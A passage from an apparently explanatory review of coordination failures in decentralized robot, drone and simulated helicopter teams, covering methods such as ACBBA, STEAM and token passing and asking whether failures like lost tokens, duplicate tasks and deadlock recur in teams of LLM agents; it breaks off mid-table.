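# Coordination failures in large robot and drone teams, and whether they recur in teams of LLM agents

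## How a team without a central controller divides its work

Coordination failures are bad outcomes caused by the way team members' actions combine. A team of robots can leave part of its job undone even when every robot works correctly. Researchers have studied such failures in large teams of robots, drones and software agents for more than twenty years. Developers now report similar-looking problems in teams of LLM agents, which are programs that use a large language model (LLM, the kind of model behind Claude and ChatGPT) to choose actions, use tools and work towards a goal over many steps. Whether these are the same problems depends on how each team divides its work.

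In a simple example, three drones, A, B and C, have to search four areas after a flood. Areas 1, 2 and 3 lie side by side along a river, and area 4 is some way off. No drone commands the others. Each announces by radio which areas it will take and how much flying each area adds to its route. If two drones claim the same area, the one that would add less flying keeps it. A drone that loses an area also gives up every area it meant to search afterwards, because it planned that part of its route from the lost area. It then plans again. If every message arrives, A searches area 1 and then area 2, B searches area 4, and C searches area 3.

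Suppose A's claim to area 2 reaches B but not C. C's records still show area 2 as free, so C announces that it will search area 3 and then area 2. A receives the announcement and keeps area 2 because its own figure is lower than C's. The rules don't require A to reply, so both A and C search area 2.

A missing message can also leave an area with no drone. A runs low on charge, hands area 2 to C by radio and removes it from its own list. B receives the message and records C as the new holder. C does not receive it and still lists A as the holder, so each of the three drones leaves the area to another.

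Repeating each claim every few minutes would fix the double search, but one late claim can still send two drones to new destinations. This time B plans to search area 2 and then area 4, and sets off without receiving A's claim to area 2. When A repeats the claim, B receives it and gives up both areas, although no other drone had claimed area 4. By now B is close to area 3, so it can claim that area with less extra flying than C, which is still on its way there. C gives up area 3 and turns towards area 4.

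A widely studied method, ACBBA, uses the rule about giving up later areas. It is one of six methods that Lott and Honary (2026) compared in simulation in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*. In ACBBA, each robot keeps an ordered list of tasks called a bundle, and a robot that loses one task releases that task and all the later ones. In PI, another of the six, the robot removes only the lost task and recalculates the rest.

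*Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026) reports a companion simulation in which four robots visited ten targets in 300 different layouts, first with every message delivered and then with a quarter of them dropped at random. Dropping messages raised the ACBBA team's total travel by 19.7% when each robot planned one task at a time, and by 64.7% when it could plan up to twelve. Lott and Honary suggest that longer bundles leave more out-of-date commitments unresolved, which fits the results, though they did not measure the commitments themselves. The increase in travel under PI grew similarly, from 32.7% to 78.1%, so ACBBA's release of later tasks cannot be the whole explanation.

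### Why designers avoid a central controller

One solution would be to have a single computer assign all the areas. A planner with information from the whole team can weigh every task against every other, and it would avoid assigning area 2 to two drones. The drawbacks grow with the size of the team. *A Market Approach to Multirobot Coordination* lists the usual difficulties: planning becomes intractable for large groups, the planner responds slowly to changes around a distant robot, the robots have to send it a lot of data, and the team has a single point of failure.

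A leader may also be unable to reach every member by radio in caves, under water or in an enemy's airspace, as *Decentralized Collision-Free Control of Multiple Robots in 2D and 3D Spaces* (2017) points out. The leader needs more memory and a stronger radio, which cost money, while robots that only have to talk to their neighbours can use cheap hardware.

Without a central controller, designers give up a place where anyone can look up the state of the whole team. Each member acts on its own records, which can disagree with the others'. After the failed handover in the flood example, A's and B's records assigned area 2 to C, while C's records still assigned it to A. None of the three could detect the mismatch from its own records alone.

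Size makes this worse, according to *Handling coordination failures in large-scale multi-agent systems* (2006), because members can no longer observe one another and the number of possible coordination failures grows exponentially. For example, ten drones that each pick one of ten areas can do so in ten billion ways, and only about one in 2,750 of those gives every drone its own area. Scerri, Xu and colleagues (2004) reported in *Scaling Teamwork to Very Large Teams* that they ran into fundamental limits of teamwork models when they tried to build teams with hundreds of members. They responded by organising the members into subteams that change as the work changes.

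### Four ways of dividing the work

Robot and LLM teams both divide work using four basic methods, often in combination. All four create commitments. A commitment is an agent's promise to do a task or hold a role, which other agents rely on until it finishes the task or openly drops it.

In a team with an agreed plan, every member holds a copy of the plan and knows its own part. Joint intentions theory, a formal account of teammates' obligations to one another, belongs to this tradition. The main risk is disagreement, in which members execute different plans when they should be executing the same one. Some designs try to avoid this by having each robot calculate the whole assignment from the same information. In Lott and Honary's tests, one such design, DMCHBA, reached a complete and stable assignment before the robots began to move, at every level of message loss tried. That result follows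 almost directly from the set-up, because every robot started with the same correct map and the method had no messages of its own to lose. Once robots move, they have to learn each other's positions by radio, and the information they calculate from can begin to differ.

Tokens and locks give one agent at a time the exclusive right to act. A token is a message that stands for a task, a resource or a piece of information, and only its current holder may act on it. Xu, Scerri and colleagues proposed using tokens for anything that a very large team has to share, with an algorithm that routes them between members. A lock is a marker that reserves a task or file for one agent until that agent removes it. As long as only one copy of a token exists, two drones cannot both act on it, but the whole team depends on the holder. A lease reduces that dependence because it is a lock or token that expires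 unless its holder renews it. However, a slow holder may still be working when a second agent takes over.

Auctions let members compete for tasks by stating how much effort each task would take them, as the flood drones did with their extra flying. *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination* (Dias, Zlot and colleagues, 2005) surveyed uses that range from mapping and exploration to robot soccer. Auctions handle the loss of a member better than tokens do, because an area that no drone has claimed remains open to all of them. They handle missing bids less well, because two drones can each reasonably record themselves as the winner.

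The remaining method brings back part of the central controller. An agent or program called an orchestrator splits up the job and assigns the pieces to other agents, the workers. This arrangement suits LLM agents fairly well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a defined request and result, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers. However, the orchestrator's weaknesses become the team's. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that if the orchestrator splits the job badly, the workers generally cannot tell, because they do not see the whole task.

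An orchestrator can assign work without tracking the state of the whole team. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes one such design at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. A planner issues tasks without being told which workers, if any, have picked them up, and it gets the outcome from the report a worker hands back.

### How the division breaks down

Three failure modes correspond to the three outcomes in the flood.

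- Conflicting commitments are commitments that the team cannot carry out together, such as two agents owning one task or pursuing incompatible goals. A and C, each with area 2 on its list, are a case of this.
- A lost token is a token or lock whose holder has failed, forgotten it or gone out of contact, so that nobody does the task and nobody else may. Area 2 became one when A's handover to C went missing.
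- Cascading reallocation is a chain in which reassigning one task forces the reassignment of others, as when B lost area 2 and C ended up at area 4. If agents keep switching assignments or undoing each other's edits without progress, the result is churn.

Two further problems are contention and deadlock. Contention is competition for a shared resource that leaves agents waiting or retrying. In the Lott and Honary benchmark, a robot announces the next square it means to enter. If another robot occupies or has claimed that square, the first robot looks for another path, waits, or sets the target aside for a while. Contention normally eases when traffic thins out, but a deadlock does not, because each agent in a circle is waiting for something the next one holds. For example, if A needs the square where B stands, B needs C's, and C needs A's, they will wait forever if all three simply wait.

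Hardware faults can trigger any of these. Dias, Zinck and colleagues, in *Robust Multirobot Coordination in Dynamic Environments*, distinguish lost communication, partial robot malfunction, and complete robot failure, which they call robot death. Kaminka (2009), in *Detecting Disagreements in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Teams*, notes that even intermittent failures of sensing, action or communication can be enough to make agents fail to meet their commitments to others.

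Still, a dead robot explains only the loss of that robot. If its teammates go on avoiding the area it held, the further loss comes from how the team handles commitments. Researchers call such failures emergent, meaning that they arise from the interaction between members and may not show up in tests of one member. An engineer who tested drone C on its own would have found nothing wrong with it, because a drone on its own has no teammate whose message can go missing. But anyone with a log of all the radio messages could trace what happened to area 2 step by step. Reid and colleagues make the general point that combining safe agents does not guarantee a safe group.

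In one of their hypothetical examples, a forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500, and a purchasing agent then orders materials for the larger number. The mistake spreads through the agents' interaction, but it starts as an ordinary fault in the forecasting agent, which testing that agent on the chart could have caught.

### Several instances of one model

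An LLM by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software turns some of its output into actions, such as running a command or opening a file, and returns the results as new text. The model then chooses the next action, and the loop repeats. Developers can run many instances of the same model. Each instance has its own context window, the text it can take into account at one time, so what one instance has read is not available to the others until they receive it in a file or a message.

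Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes teams in its programming tool, Claude Code, in which one session leads and the others work as teammates. The sessions share a list of tasks, each marked pending, in progress or completed, and a lock on the list prevents two teammates from claiming the same task at once. Each agent also has a mailbox, which is a file on disk. The teammates receive written instructions from the lead but not its earlier conversation.

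Messages rarely vanish unnoticed at this level, as they can between drones, because the sender gets an error if Claude Code cannot write to the recipient's mailbox. Information still goes missing when teammates finish a task without marking it as completed, which sometimes happens and leaves every task that depends on it blocked. Two teammates who edit the same file can also overwrite each other's work. Many such overwrites result from a stale read, in which an agent acts on information that another agent has changed since it was read.

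LLM agents may also be less reliable than the flood drones, which followed their rules exactly. An LLM agent receives its rules as text, and Reid and colleagues warn that it may lose track of earlier instructions as its context fills up, or act differently under identical conditions. Some failures that look like coordination problems may therefore begin with a single agent breaking the rules.

The other difference is in how ties are broken. The drones ran identical software but started from different places, and the rule about extra flying used that difference to separate them. Anthropic observes that LLM agents differ from one another in their context, surrounding software and underlying model. When all of these are the same or nearly so, the agents tend to make the same choice and have no basis for deciding which one should give way.

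### When a robot failure predicts an LLM failure

"Predict" needs a strict meaning here because loose resemblances between robot teams and LLM teams are easy to find. A robot-team failure predicts an LLM-team failure only if the same conditions are present in the LLM team and observers have seen the same outcome there. For a lost token, the conditions are that one agent holds an exclusive right to a task, the agent can stop work without giving up the right, and the right does not expire. The outcome is that the task is left undone while the other agents avoid it.

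Both halves of the test can fail. Two LLM agents may duplicate work, as in the flood, because they received the same instructions and made the same choice. No message went missing, so the case isn't evidence about missing messages. In other cases, the outcome may be absent because a designer removed the condition. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a team of 16 agents in which each agent claimed a task by adding a small lock file to a shared code repository. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another, whereas a drone that misses a radio message gets no such correction.

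A match on both halves also does not show how often the failure happens. Much of the evidence on robots comes from simulations, in which researchers choose the rate of message loss. Much of the evidence on LLM teams comes from developers' accounts of their own systems, which include only what the developers noticed and thought worth reporting. If developers do not mention deadlock, that is only weak evidence that it did not occur.

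## Helicopter teams in simulation: commitments left standing after a teammate failed

One early list of coordination failures belongs to both kinds of evidence, because the failures happened in a simulation and the agents' developer compiled the list. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes software pilots that flew helicopters in a commercial battlefield simulator for military training. The simulator's built-in vehicles could follow a route in formation or attack an objective, but a human controller had to guide them from one task to the next (Hill, Chen and colleagues, *Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield*, 1997). The developers wanted pilots that could fly a whole mission as a team.

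In a typical mission, a company of up to eight attack helicopters flew 25 to 50 kilometres to a holding area. One or two scouts went ahead to check the battle position, from which the company would attack, and radioed back when the others could move up. The pilots then hid behind ridges, rose briefly to fire missiles, and regrouped for the flight home.

Each pilot ran on its own copy of Soar, a program that selects a plan when its starting conditions are met and drops it when its ending conditions are met. The developers wrote extra plans by hand to coordinate the pilots. One plan sent the scout forward, and another made it report to the pilots waiting behind. Each pilot also had a partner, such as the helicopter it followed in formation, and in time the pilots in the company coordinated entirely through these partners.

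This worked well enough for two or three pilots facing a few enemy vehicles. It broke down in demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996, as the developers added pilots and vehicles and the human pilots who advised them specified more complex missions. *Teamwork in Real-world, Dynamic Environments* (Tambe, 1996) describes one of these, a three-day exercise in October 1995 with up to 400 agents on the simulated battlefield.

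### The nine failures

Tambe's 1997 list has nine entries, roughly in the order in which the developers met them. In three, pilots waited for somebody who was never going to act:

- A company waited indefinitely at the holding area for a report from its only scout, which had crashed into a hillside.
- A scout was the only helicopter to reach the holding area. It checked the battle position anyway and then waited indefinitely for a company that no longer existed.
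- A company's orders did not assign the scouting role to anyone, so all its members stopped at the holding point and waited.

The scout's crash meets the conditions for a lost token, although the design had no tokens. Only the scout was supposed to check the battle position, its crash did not release that role, and the role had no time limit. The surviving helicopters still worked, but their pilots had a plan only for receiving the scout's report. This was not a deadlock, because the scout was not waiting for anything.

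Two failures began with lost messages. In one, pilots who were busy with other tasks never took in a commander's instructions. In another exercise, two companies accidentally used the same radio channels. The interference destroyed one commander's first message, and that commander's company stalled indefinitely.

In three more cases, one pilot acted on information or orders without coordinating with its teammates. A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. According to Tambe's 1996 paper, what appears to be the same incident happened because the enemy had shot down the commander's partner, its link to the rest of the company. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle that the company was trying to avoid and told nobody, so the company planned an unnecessary detour. A third pilot processed its orders before its teammates did and left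 for the battle position without them.

In the last case, every helicopter ran out of ammunition and the company failed to infer that its mission could not continue.

Tambe traces these failures to what the pilots' programs left out. Each program represented its own pilot's activities but did not distinguish those the whole company did together, such as an attack, from those each pilot did alone, such as hiding behind a ridge. In a smaller example from the 1996 paper, the leader of a formation reached a waypoint, but some of the pilots behind it concluded that they had not, because each one measured only its own distance to the waypoint.

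The developers first tried adding more hand-written plans, but they could write a plan for a failure only after it had happened, and new failures kept appearing as the missions grew.

### Joint intentions theory

Tambe instead gave every pilot a general model of teammates' obligations to one another, which he took from joint intentions theory. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) illustrates the theory with two drivers. A leads and B follows until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up leading B there, and nothing in the agreement stops him from speeding away. B may also see A make a turn and wrongly conclude that A can no longer lead.

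Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast such a convoy with ordinary traffic, in which drivers also coordinate but have no goal in common. What a convoy has in addition, according to the theory, is a joint commitment, formally called a joint persistent goal. The definition relies on mutual belief: every member believes something, believes that the others believe it, believes that they believe that everyone believes it, and so on without end. (In a software pilot, a belief is just a stored record.) Let *p* stand for the completion of the team's task and *q* for the reason the task matters. A team has a joint persistent goal to achieve *p* if three conditions hold:

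1. All members mutually believe that *p* is currently false.
2. All members mutually know that they want *p* to become true.
3. Until they mutually know that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant (because *q* is false), they mutually believe that each of them holds *p* as a weak goal.

A member holds *p* as a weak goal in either of two situations. Normally, it believes that *p* is still false and wants it to become true. In the other situation, it has privately discovered that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, and is committed to making this mutually believed. For example, a pilot who learns that the battle position no longer matters can stop trying to reach it, but still has to tell the company.

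The definition needs the weak goal because teammates find things out at different times. If every member had to keep pursuing *p* until the whole team mutually believed the task was over, a member who privately discovered that *p* was impossible would still have to drop it at once, and the joint goal would end before the team had agreed on anything. If everyone could instead quit as soon as mutual belief lapsed, any doubt about a teammate would end the agreement.

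Levesque and colleagues argue that members can reasonably keep working after losing track of one another, because a partner who learns that the work is futile is committed to saying so. That argument fails when the partner has crashed and cannot report, and the company at the holding area was relying on such a report. Levesque and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that a team can always reach the correct mutual belief, though they mention in a footnote that *q* could include an expiry date. A scouting role with an expiry date would have worked like a lease, and the company would have stopped waiting when it ran out.

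The duty to tell teammates would have directly prevented only two of the nine failures. It would have required the commander to announce the end of the engagement before leaving, and the pilot who destroyed the enemy vehicle to report that the detour was now irrelevant.

The early departure and the instructions sent to busy pilots call for a procedure to make sure that everyone has committed before anyone starts. The duty to tell teammates helps a company whose scout has crashed, or a scout whose company has vanished, only if a survivor notices the loss and works out what it means for the mission. The unassigned role and the empty magazines also require somebody to draw a conclusion about the whole team. When two companies jam each other's radio, the messages don't get through.

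### How STEAM applies the theory

Tambe built the theory into a program called STEAM, a set of 283 general rules that run inside each pilot. In addition to each pilot's individual plans, STEAM has team plans, which belong to a whole company or a subteam. Every pilot keeps its own copy of a "team state", which records what the team is supposed to mutually believe.

To start a team plan, the leader broadcasts a request and commits to the plan. The other members wait for the request, then broadcast their own commitments in turn. The plan begins once everyone has committed, and the leader repeats its request if that takes too long. This stops a pilot from setting off alone. It also helps with the busy pilots and the jammed radio, because a missing reply triggers another attempt. Members follow the leader's choice of plan even if they disagree with it.

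A pilot can end a team plan only by updating the team state, which normally means telling the others. For instance, a pilot that sees enemy tanks on the route broadcasts that the company should stop following the flight plan and evade, and includes the tanks' position so that everyone can turn the right way.

STEAM handles missing teammates by recording how a team plan depends on its members' roles. There are three basic relationships:

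- In an AND-combination, the plan needs every role. Waiting while a scout checks the battle position is one of these, because it needs both the scouts and the pilots who wait.
- In an OR-combination, one working member is enough. An attack can continue after some helicopters run out of ammunition, but not after all of them do.
- In a role dependency, one member's role requires another's, as when a pilot follows the lead helicopter.

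When a pilot infers that a role has failed and that the team plan needs it, the company starts a repair, which is itself a team plan. Pilots look for a member or subteam able to take over, excluding any whose current role is also critical. The replacement announces the change and drops its less important commitments. Tambe argues that excluding members in critical roles and limiting each new assignment to the current team plan prevent side effects elsewhere in the team. He bases this on the design and did not measure how often one reassignment led to another.

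His 1996 paper works through an example using an earlier version of the model. Five helicopters, Cheetah41 to Cheetah45, are on a mission when Cheetah41, the commander and scout, crashes. Cheetah43 becomes the scout because it is the only remaining helicopter that can scout, and Cheetah42 takes command because it is next in the chain of command. Since only one helicopter could replace the scout, the example does not test what happens when two pilots volunteer at once.

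Replacement also requires a spare. In the original case of the crashed scout, Tambe reports that no repair was possible, but STEAM enabled the company to recognise a complete failure and fly home.

The remaining problem was the number of messages. Radio traffic takes time, and in a hostile area it can give away a team's position. STEAM therefore makes a pilot weigh each message before sending it. Let $\tau$ be the probability that teammates do not already know the fact, $C_{mt}$ the cost to the team if they end the plan at different times as a result, and $C_c$ the cost of the message. Staying silent has an expected cost of $\tau \cdot C_{mt}$, so the pilot sends the message only if

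$$\tau \cdot C_{mt} > C_c$$

In clear weather, pilots do not announce that they have reached a waypoint, because everyone can probably see it and a misunderstanding would do little harm. They do announce enemy tanks, because the others have probably seen them too but the harm would be great if they had not. STEAM uses a similar test to decide whether a plan needs the full round of commitments before it starts.

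The test uses rough values of low, medium and high, which pilots can estimate differently. One pilot may then wait for commitments that its teammates saw no need to send. STEAM detects this when the waiting pilot receives a message that doesn't fit its current plan, and the pilot then works out how to catch up.

### How well STEAM worked

Tambe reports that almost all of the earlier failures disappeared in benchmark runs of the attack mission, and he explains which mechanism deals with each of the nine. He does not give the number of runs or compare failure rates before and after. STEAM teams also took part in about ten large exercises, where expert human pilots set the missions and evaluated the teams favourably. This is reasonable evidence that the teams could complete missions, but it does not show how often the repairs worked.

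The measured results are mostly about messages. Tambe compared three versions of a four-pilot team under six conditions, which varied visibility, the cost of messages, who could hear the radio, the priority of attacking simultaneously, and whether the company could halt along the way. The "balanced" team used the cost test, the "cautious" team always communicated, and the "reckless" team communicated only when the possible harm was high.

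The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission under all six conditions, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team failed even under normal conditions. It got stuck on the way to the battle position after a pilot withheld a message that its teammates probably needed, because the pilot judged the possible harm to be only medium. When Tambe changed the radio arrangements to get the team past that point, it got stuck at the battle position instead.

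In a separate mission with transport helicopters, a reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, so many of the balanced team's messages were unnecessary in that case. But when the transports unexpectedly arrived late at the meeting point, the reckless team went wrong and the balanced team did not.

Pynadath and Tambe later examined the cost test more closely in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*. In their model, an armed escort destroys an enemy radar and must decide whether to tell a transport helicopter, which flies low and slowly until it knows the radar is gone. They varied the cost of the message from 0 to 1 and, separately, how easily the transport could see for itself that the radar had been destroyed. They measured how much worse each rule did than the best decision the escort could make at that moment.

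| Escort's rule | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never tell | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low cost of miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium cost of miscoordination | 0.083 | 0.587 |

STEAM did much better on average than either fixed rule, but it tended to send unnecessary messages. For any given visibility and penalty for sending a message, it either always told the transport or never did, whereas the best choice also depended on how far the transport still had to fly. In many versions of the problem, the best policy sometimes left the transport uninformed, because the benefit of establishing mutual belief, which joint intentions theory requires, did not justify the penalty.

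The transport mission needed no new coordination rules, but a simulated soccer team reused only 38% of the existing ones. STEAM's repairs depend on clear signs that a teammate has failed. Pilots in the attack mission could tell that a role was vacant when the helicopter filling it was destroyed. The soccer players had more trouble recognising when a teammate had failed, for example to complete a pass.

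### Unreliable messages and larger teams

Repeating a request makes it more likely that everyone receives it, but no number of repetitions can guarantee mutual belief. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves a general version of this using two generals who will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

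Suppose some plan for exchanging messages works, and take the one that needs the fewest deliveries. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general may ever attack alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the choice of the plan with the fewest deliveries. A plan with no messages also fails, because the second general would not know about the attack.

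The test for whether to send a message assumes that any message sent will arrive. If one pilot misses the announcement that an engagement is over, its copy of the team state differs from the others' and it stays committed to the engagement, much as in the original failures. Tambe acknowledges this limit and leaves it to future work.

How much this matters depends on the task. Halpern and Moses show that weaker forms of agreement are often achievable, such as everyone acting eventually or within a fixed period. That is enough for a company flying home, whose members can turn round at different times. The problem is more serious for a simultaneous attack. Tambe also suggested that pilots could infer their teammates' plans from their behaviour and compare them with their own. This was one of the ideas behind the monitors he and Kaminka built for these teams.

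The largest STEAM team had sixteen pilots. When a team plan needs the full round of commitments, every member has to broadcast one, so a team of 200 would need at least 200 broadcasts to start a single plan. One silent member would hold up the others unless they noticed it was missing. Tambe could not run the cautious team in real time with more than six pilots in the attack mission or seven in the transport mission, partly because each team shared one 1990s workstation. Later teams of hundreds used different methods.

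These failures happened in simulation, but the researchers did not stage them. Tambe, Johnson and colleagues (1995) point out in *Intelligent Agents for Interactive Simulation Environments* that clients commissioned such simulators for their own use, so agent developers had little freedom to arrange the world in advance or instrument it for experiments. The crashes and jammed radios therefore surprised the developers much as they might have in the field. The same lack of control makes the failures hard to count. Tambe calls his nine examples a small sample and does not report how many missions the teams flew, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them.

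## Token passing in drone teams of hundreds: lost, late and duplicated tasks

By 2004, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and their collaborators were simulating drone teams more than ten times the size of the largest STEAM team. The drones were wide area search munitions, which look for targets from the air and destroy them by flying into them. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's project page, *Cooperative Attack Munition Real Time Assessment*, the Air Force sponsors envisaged hundreds or even thousands of these munitions over a battlefield, under a few human operators.

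In *Coordinating very large groups of wide area search munitions*, Scerri, Liao and colleagues (2004) chose a "flat" organisation that did not depend on particular members, because a munition leaves the team for good when it hits a target. They demonstrated it with 200 simulated munitions supporting a manned aircraft.

Each drone had its own Machinetta proxy, a program that handled coordination while other software flew the drone. *Challenges in Building Very Large Teams* (Scerri, 2004) explains that earlier proxies could manage only small teams because they relied on accurate models of the team and its tasks. The new proxies used rough probabilities of which teammates could do which tasks. As in STEAM, a proxy had to tell teammates when a plan was over, but only those in the subteam carrying it out. For most other purposes, a proxy passed a token to one neighbour at a time.

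### How a task reaches a drone

A drone can pass tokens only to a few teammates, called its associates. The links between associates form a network in which a short chain connects any two drones. With few associates, a drone receives more tokens from each one, which helps it learn about them. Xu (2007), in *Token-Based Approach for Scalable Team Coordination*, tried linking every agent to every other. The team then needed more than 100 times as many messages as in a grid-shaped network and earned very little reward.

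A token for a role, meaning one member's part in a plan, contains a description of the task, a list of the drones that have already passed it on, and a threshold. It travels as follows:

1. A drone that learns that the conditions for a plan hold starts the plan and creates one token for each role.
2. The drone that receives a token compares its own capability for the role with the threshold. If its capability is higher and it has the time and resources, it keeps the token and does the task.
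3. Otherwise it adds itself to the list, lowers the threshold slightly and passes the token to the associate it considers the best choice.

Suppose the threshold starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.05 with each refusal. A drone with a capability of 0.7 would refuse the role if it were one of the first three to receive the token, but accept it if it were the fourth. The team therefore looks for a specialist first and settles for a less capable drone later.

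A drone uses the tokens it has already received to choose which associate to pass a token to. Xu, Scerri and colleagues, in *An Integrated Token-Based Algorithm for Scalable Coordination*, give an example in which a drone has five associates, *a* to *e*, with initial probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 of being the best choice. An earlier, related token from *b* makes *b* more promising, so the drone multiplies *b*'s probability by 1.2. Another from *c* makes *c* less promising, so the drone multiplies *c*'s probability by 0.4. The present token came from *e*, which the drone all but rules out. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.12, 0.56, 0.09, 0.23 and almost zero, and the drone passes the token to *b*.

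The direction of the change depends on the type of the earlier token. If *b* passes on a token for a firefighting role, *b* has refused that role and will probably refuse similar ones. If *b* passes on information about a fire, drones in that part of the network may be working on it and may need related tokens.

The rules for accepting roles come from LA-DCOP (low-communication approximate distributed constraint optimisation), described in *Allocating Tasks in Extreme Teams* (Scerri, Farinelli and colleagues, 2005). LA-DCOP is designed to match roles to members so that their total capability is as high as possible without overloading anyone. A drone can hold several roles at once, and it can pass on a token it already holds to accept a new one that would make better use of its capacity. An earlier paper, *Token Approach for Role Allocation in Extreme Teams* (Scerri, Farinelli and colleagues,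 2004), reports role allocation in teams of up to 200 members, about ten times as many as before.

Accepting roles one at a time can leave drones stuck when a task needs several of them together. Suppose two targets each need two drones and only two drones are free. If each accepts a role at a different target, both wait for a partner that never arrives. For such tasks, LA-DCOP issues several potential tokens for each role. A drone that accepts one stands by for the role while continuing other work. One team member manages the group of roles, and once it has a drone standing by for each, it hands out the real tokens and releases the spare drones. This avoids the waiting, but if the manager crashes before it hands out the real tokens, the whole group of roles can be lost.

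Small robot teams have also used token passing for joint tasks. *Assignment of dynamically perceived tasks by token passing in multirobot systems* (Farinelli, Iocchi and colleagues, 2006) tested it in simulation and on real robots that had to collect scattered objects that each needed two robots.

LA-DCOP performs worse when tasks are far apart, because the effort a new task takes depends on where a robot's other tasks take it. *Allocating Spatially Distributed Tasks in Large, Dynamic Robot Teams* (Okamoto, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) added acceptance rules that account for a robot's existing commitments, and these performed much better than the basic version.

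### Why the token must be neither lost nor copied

Giving each new task exactly one token rules out double assignment without any drone having to know what the rest of the team is doing. Only the drone holding the token has the right to do the task, and passing the token on transfers that right to the receiver, so a task never has more than one holder.

The argument fails if a drone copies the token, because two drones can then hold the same task. In Xu's design, drones may not copy or resend a token, which avoids duplicated tasks but risks losing some.

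Resending a token is risky because the sender doesn't know whether the first one arrived. Suppose drone A passes a role to B and receives no acknowledgement. Either the token was lost, or B has it and the acknowledgement was lost. Halpern and Moses's two generals faced the same difficulty. A can safely repeat the message to B if the token has a serial number, because B can discard a second copy. But if B stays silent, A eventually has to decide whether to offer the role to C and risk a duplicate, or hold back and risk leaving the task undone. A late token adds to the risk of duplication because it can still reach B after C has taken the role.

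Even rare losses add up when drones pass a token many times. If each pass had a 1% chance of losing the token and a role needed 20 passes to find a taker, about 18% of roles would be lost. A plan that needed four such roles would lose at least one of them about 55% of the time. These figures are illustrative and assume that drones never resend a failed message.

### What the simulations showed

*Techniques and Directions for Building Very Large Agent Teams* (Scerri, Giampapa and Sycara, 2005) reports building teams of hundreds of cooperating agents and testing specific behaviours among tens of thousands. Xu and colleagues tested the integrated method on a simulated team of 400 drones searching a hostile area. Each drone had four associates on average. The team received 200 pieces of information, scattered at random, and 50 possible plans, each with four conditions and four roles. A drone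 needed an airspace token before it could carry out its role. The researchers divided the airspace into 50 regions with three tokens each, so at most three drones could use a region at once. The team earned 10 points for each plan in which drones completed all four roles, for a maximum of 500.

Over 100 trials, drones that used earlier tokens to route later ones earned almost twice the reward of drones that passed tokens at random. The number of messages per drone stayed roughly constant as the team grew from 200 to 800. In Xu's later comparison with auctions, in which 100 agents shared out many tasks, the token method earned more than half the auction's reward with about a tenth of the messages.

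These are good results for efficiency, but they provide little evidence about lost tokens. Xu's simulator had a setting for the probability that a message would fail, which Xu listed among the most important settings, but the published comparisons vary other things, such as team size, the number of tasks and the shape of the network. The simulator's rules also prevented resources from being lost. With only three tokens per airspace region, each loss would have removed a third of the region's capacity, and a plan could fail if a single role went unfilled.

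A role could still be lost even if every message was delivered. Xu limited how many times drones could pass on a role token, so that it would not circulate forever. The published procedure does nothing more with a token that reaches the limit, so the task is left undone unless another part of the system detects the problem. The falling threshold makes this less likely because later recipients accept tokens more readily. In the comparison with auctions, Xu let drones pass on each task token until one of them accepted it.

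### What happened in flight

A few years later the group and an industrial partner, L-3 Communications, put Machinetta on real aircraft. *Transitioning Multiagent Technology to UAV Applications* (Scerri, Von Gonten and colleagues, 2008) describes drones with 60-inch wingspans that searched for radio transmitters. During the first live flights, a drone occasionally circled a single point instead of continuing its search.

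Machinetta had been sending new waypoints very often, and commands for different drones sometimes collided on the radio link. When a collision destroyed a drone's next waypoint, the drone flew to the last one it had and circled there until another arrived. Carnegie Mellon's own simulator had not shown this behaviour, but L-3's did because it modelled the network and used the same interface software as the aircraft.

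Messages really were lost here, but they were commands from Machinetta to an autopilot, not task tokens. The next command ended the problem, whereas no later message would automatically replace a lost role token. Scerri and colleagues point out that the outcome could have been much worse if the drones had been designed to hold their course and speed when no message came. In a very early simulation, another unplanned behaviour had sent the drones out of the area completely.

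The flying teams did pass tokens, but these contained planned flight paths, which each drone used to avoid searching where others were about to search. If a token failed to arrive, the drone assumed that its teammate was moving at random from its last known position, and the two might search some of the same ground. Scerri and colleagues call this approach very robust to message loss. A path token gives its holder information but no exclusive right, so a drone that misses one can guess and carry on. The flights are therefore weak evidence about how a team would cope with lost role tokens.

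### Duplicate plans and the chance of noticing them

Unique tokens do not prevent two drones from starting the same plan. Suppose a firefighting plan requires both a fire alarm and a report of smoke. Both facts travel round the team, so two drones can each learn of both and start the plan. Each drone then creates its own set of role tokens, so the team has two tokens for every job even though no drone has copied one.

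Xu counted such duplicates in four simulated settings with different mixes of tasks and resources. The table gives averages for some of these settings, each named for what it imitated.

| Setting | Team size | Plans started | Duplicates | Duplicates not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 100 | 43.6 | 13.6 | 0 |
| Drones | 200 | 71.1 | 46.9 | 0.5 |
| Drones | 500 | 155.9 | 132.0 | 1.8 |
| Robot soccer | 500 | 4,564.6 | 4,548.6 | 77.6 |
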